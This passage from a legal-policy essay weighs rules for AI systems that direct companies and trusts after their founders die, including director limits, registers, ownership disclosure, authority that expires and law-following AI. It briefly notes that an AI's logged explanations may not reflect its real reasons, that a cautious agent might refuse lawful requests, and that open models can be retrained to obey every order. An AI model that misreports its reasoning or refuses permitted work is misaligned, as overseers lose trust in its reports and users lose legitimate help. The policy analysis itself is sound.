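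The obvious way to evade the rule is to pay someone to be the director and do nothing. Someone who directed 400 AI-run companies and worked forty hours a week could give each company only six minutes a week. The rule would therefore need to limit how many companies one person can direct, give that person the power to stop the AI, and make them liable if they ignored clear signs of trouble. A shop like Andon Market could comply easily. At a trading firm, a human could not approve thousands of trades a second, so the law would have to accept a human who set the system's limits and could halt it.

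Ruth already meets this requirement, so the third case needs a further rule. Legislators could void any term that forces a trustee to obey an AI or punishes her for refusing, including a term that requires a trust protector to dismiss her. Helen could still look for a trustee who would never refuse, but she could not be sure that later trustees would be as obedient.

This rule can interfere with useful arrangements, because people sometimes bind trustees for good reasons. A father who distrusts his brother's judgement may require the brother, as trustee, to keep the whole fund in an index of shares. The law can allow that and still forbid Helen's arrangement, because a judge can tell from the father's instruction what it requires, while nobody can know in advance what a stand-in will order in 2070.

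### Registers, records and beneficial owners

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre propose measures including registration and human-readable records. Both would help expose hidden control, such as one stand-in directing twenty companies that buy shares in the same business. A register showing which AI system managed each company would reveal the connection, and readable records would show what the system had been trying to do.

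A founder could evade the register by using several systems with the same goals, or by leaving the AI unregistered and giving a human the title of manager. An AI's written explanation of a decision may not be the real reason for it, so investigators would need to compare the explanations in its records with the trades. Requiring everyone to register would also be intrusive, because a tenant who uses an AI to argue about a boiler should not have to tell the state. Legislators could limit registration to systems that control more than a certain amount of property, and keep the detailed records private unless a regulator or court asks for them.

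Another way to reduce secrecy is to require companies to disclose their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required many companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least a quarter of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's value for identifying these owners.

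Even a strict version would leave a gap when there is no living human at the end of the chain, because a company that follows a dead founder's stand-in could truthfully report that no individual controls it. The law should require such a company to name the AI system and everyone who can retrain, update or switch it off, because whoever can change the stand-in has more power over the money than Ruth does. A founder could still lie or use a false name, but that would at least be an offence prosecutors could prove.

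The main drawback of ownership registers is the loss of privacy. Some owners have reason to hide from a violent former partner or kidnappers. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that opened these registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with private life. A register that only officials, banks and journalists with a good reason could search would address much of that concern and still help to expose a hidden stand-in.

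### Authority with an expiry date

An agent's authority already ends when the person who appointed the agent dies, but a duty to obey an AI under a trust or a company's operating agreement does not end when its creator dies. Legislators could extend the agency rule so that any such duty lapsed a year after the creator's death. Ruth could still ask the stand-in for advice, and would be wise to if Leo has a severe disability and the system has a record of which carers suit him. Because the advice would remain available, the rule would do very little harm to legitimate users.

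Helen could try to avoid the rule by calling the system an investment model instead of a replica, so the rule should apply to any AI that a trustee or manager must obey, whether or not it imitates someone. She might also leave Leo an allowance on condition that he renews the stand-in's authority every year. A court would need the power to strike out that condition, because otherwise the renewal would not really be his choice.

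Limits on how long a trust can last apply to both the money and the instructions. Many states have abandoned the rule against perpetuities, and a state that restored it would probably lose trust business to South Dakota. A federal tax rule would be harder to escape. The Obama administration proposed ending the tax exemption for long-lived family trusts after 90 years, but Congress did not agree. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's evidence suggests that such a change could work, since most of the donors they studied seem to have wanted perpetual trusts for the tax advantage.

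A 90-year exemption would still allow a fortune that reinvested everything at a 5% return, in an economy growing at 2%, to increase its share of the country's wealth about 14-fold. With a 30-year limit, the increase would be only about 2.4-fold. But the shorter limit would disrupt ordinary arrangements, such as a trust that supports a disabled child for life, so it would need exceptions for those as well as for charities and pension funds. A founder who did not care about tax could also put the money into a company, which has no fixed lifespan, and the limit on obedience would matter more in that case.

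### AI that must obey the law

*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, instead proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to, and imposing legal duties on the agents without giving them rights. A human employee can refuse to forge an invoice or help with a coup. If AI agents replaced such employees, agents that refused illegal orders would restore part of that check. They would also help in LoPucki's example of a founder who tells software to maximise returns and hopes not to find out how it does so.

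Giving an AI duties but no rights could conflict with some of the bans. Utah defines legal personhood as "rights and obligations", so a court might have to decide whether a duty placed on an AI was a forbidden step towards personhood. Ohio's bill would void any attempt to hold an AI liable. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring developers and operators to build and run agents that refuse illegal orders. Developers and operators have money to pay fines, and a court can question them.

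Someone determined to break the law could retrain an openly available model to obey every order. A cautious agent might also refuse honest users' lawful requests when the law was unclear. In a country that made criticism of the government a crime, an agent that followed every law would help enforce that ban. This is a reason to limit the duty to serious and widely accepted prohibitions, such as those on fraud and violence.

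Making AI stand-ins obey the law also doesn't limit the power that a founder can keep lawfully. Without breaking any law, a stand-in could direct Helen's South Dakota trust for 300 years, lobby each year for lower taxes, and declare every dollar it spent.
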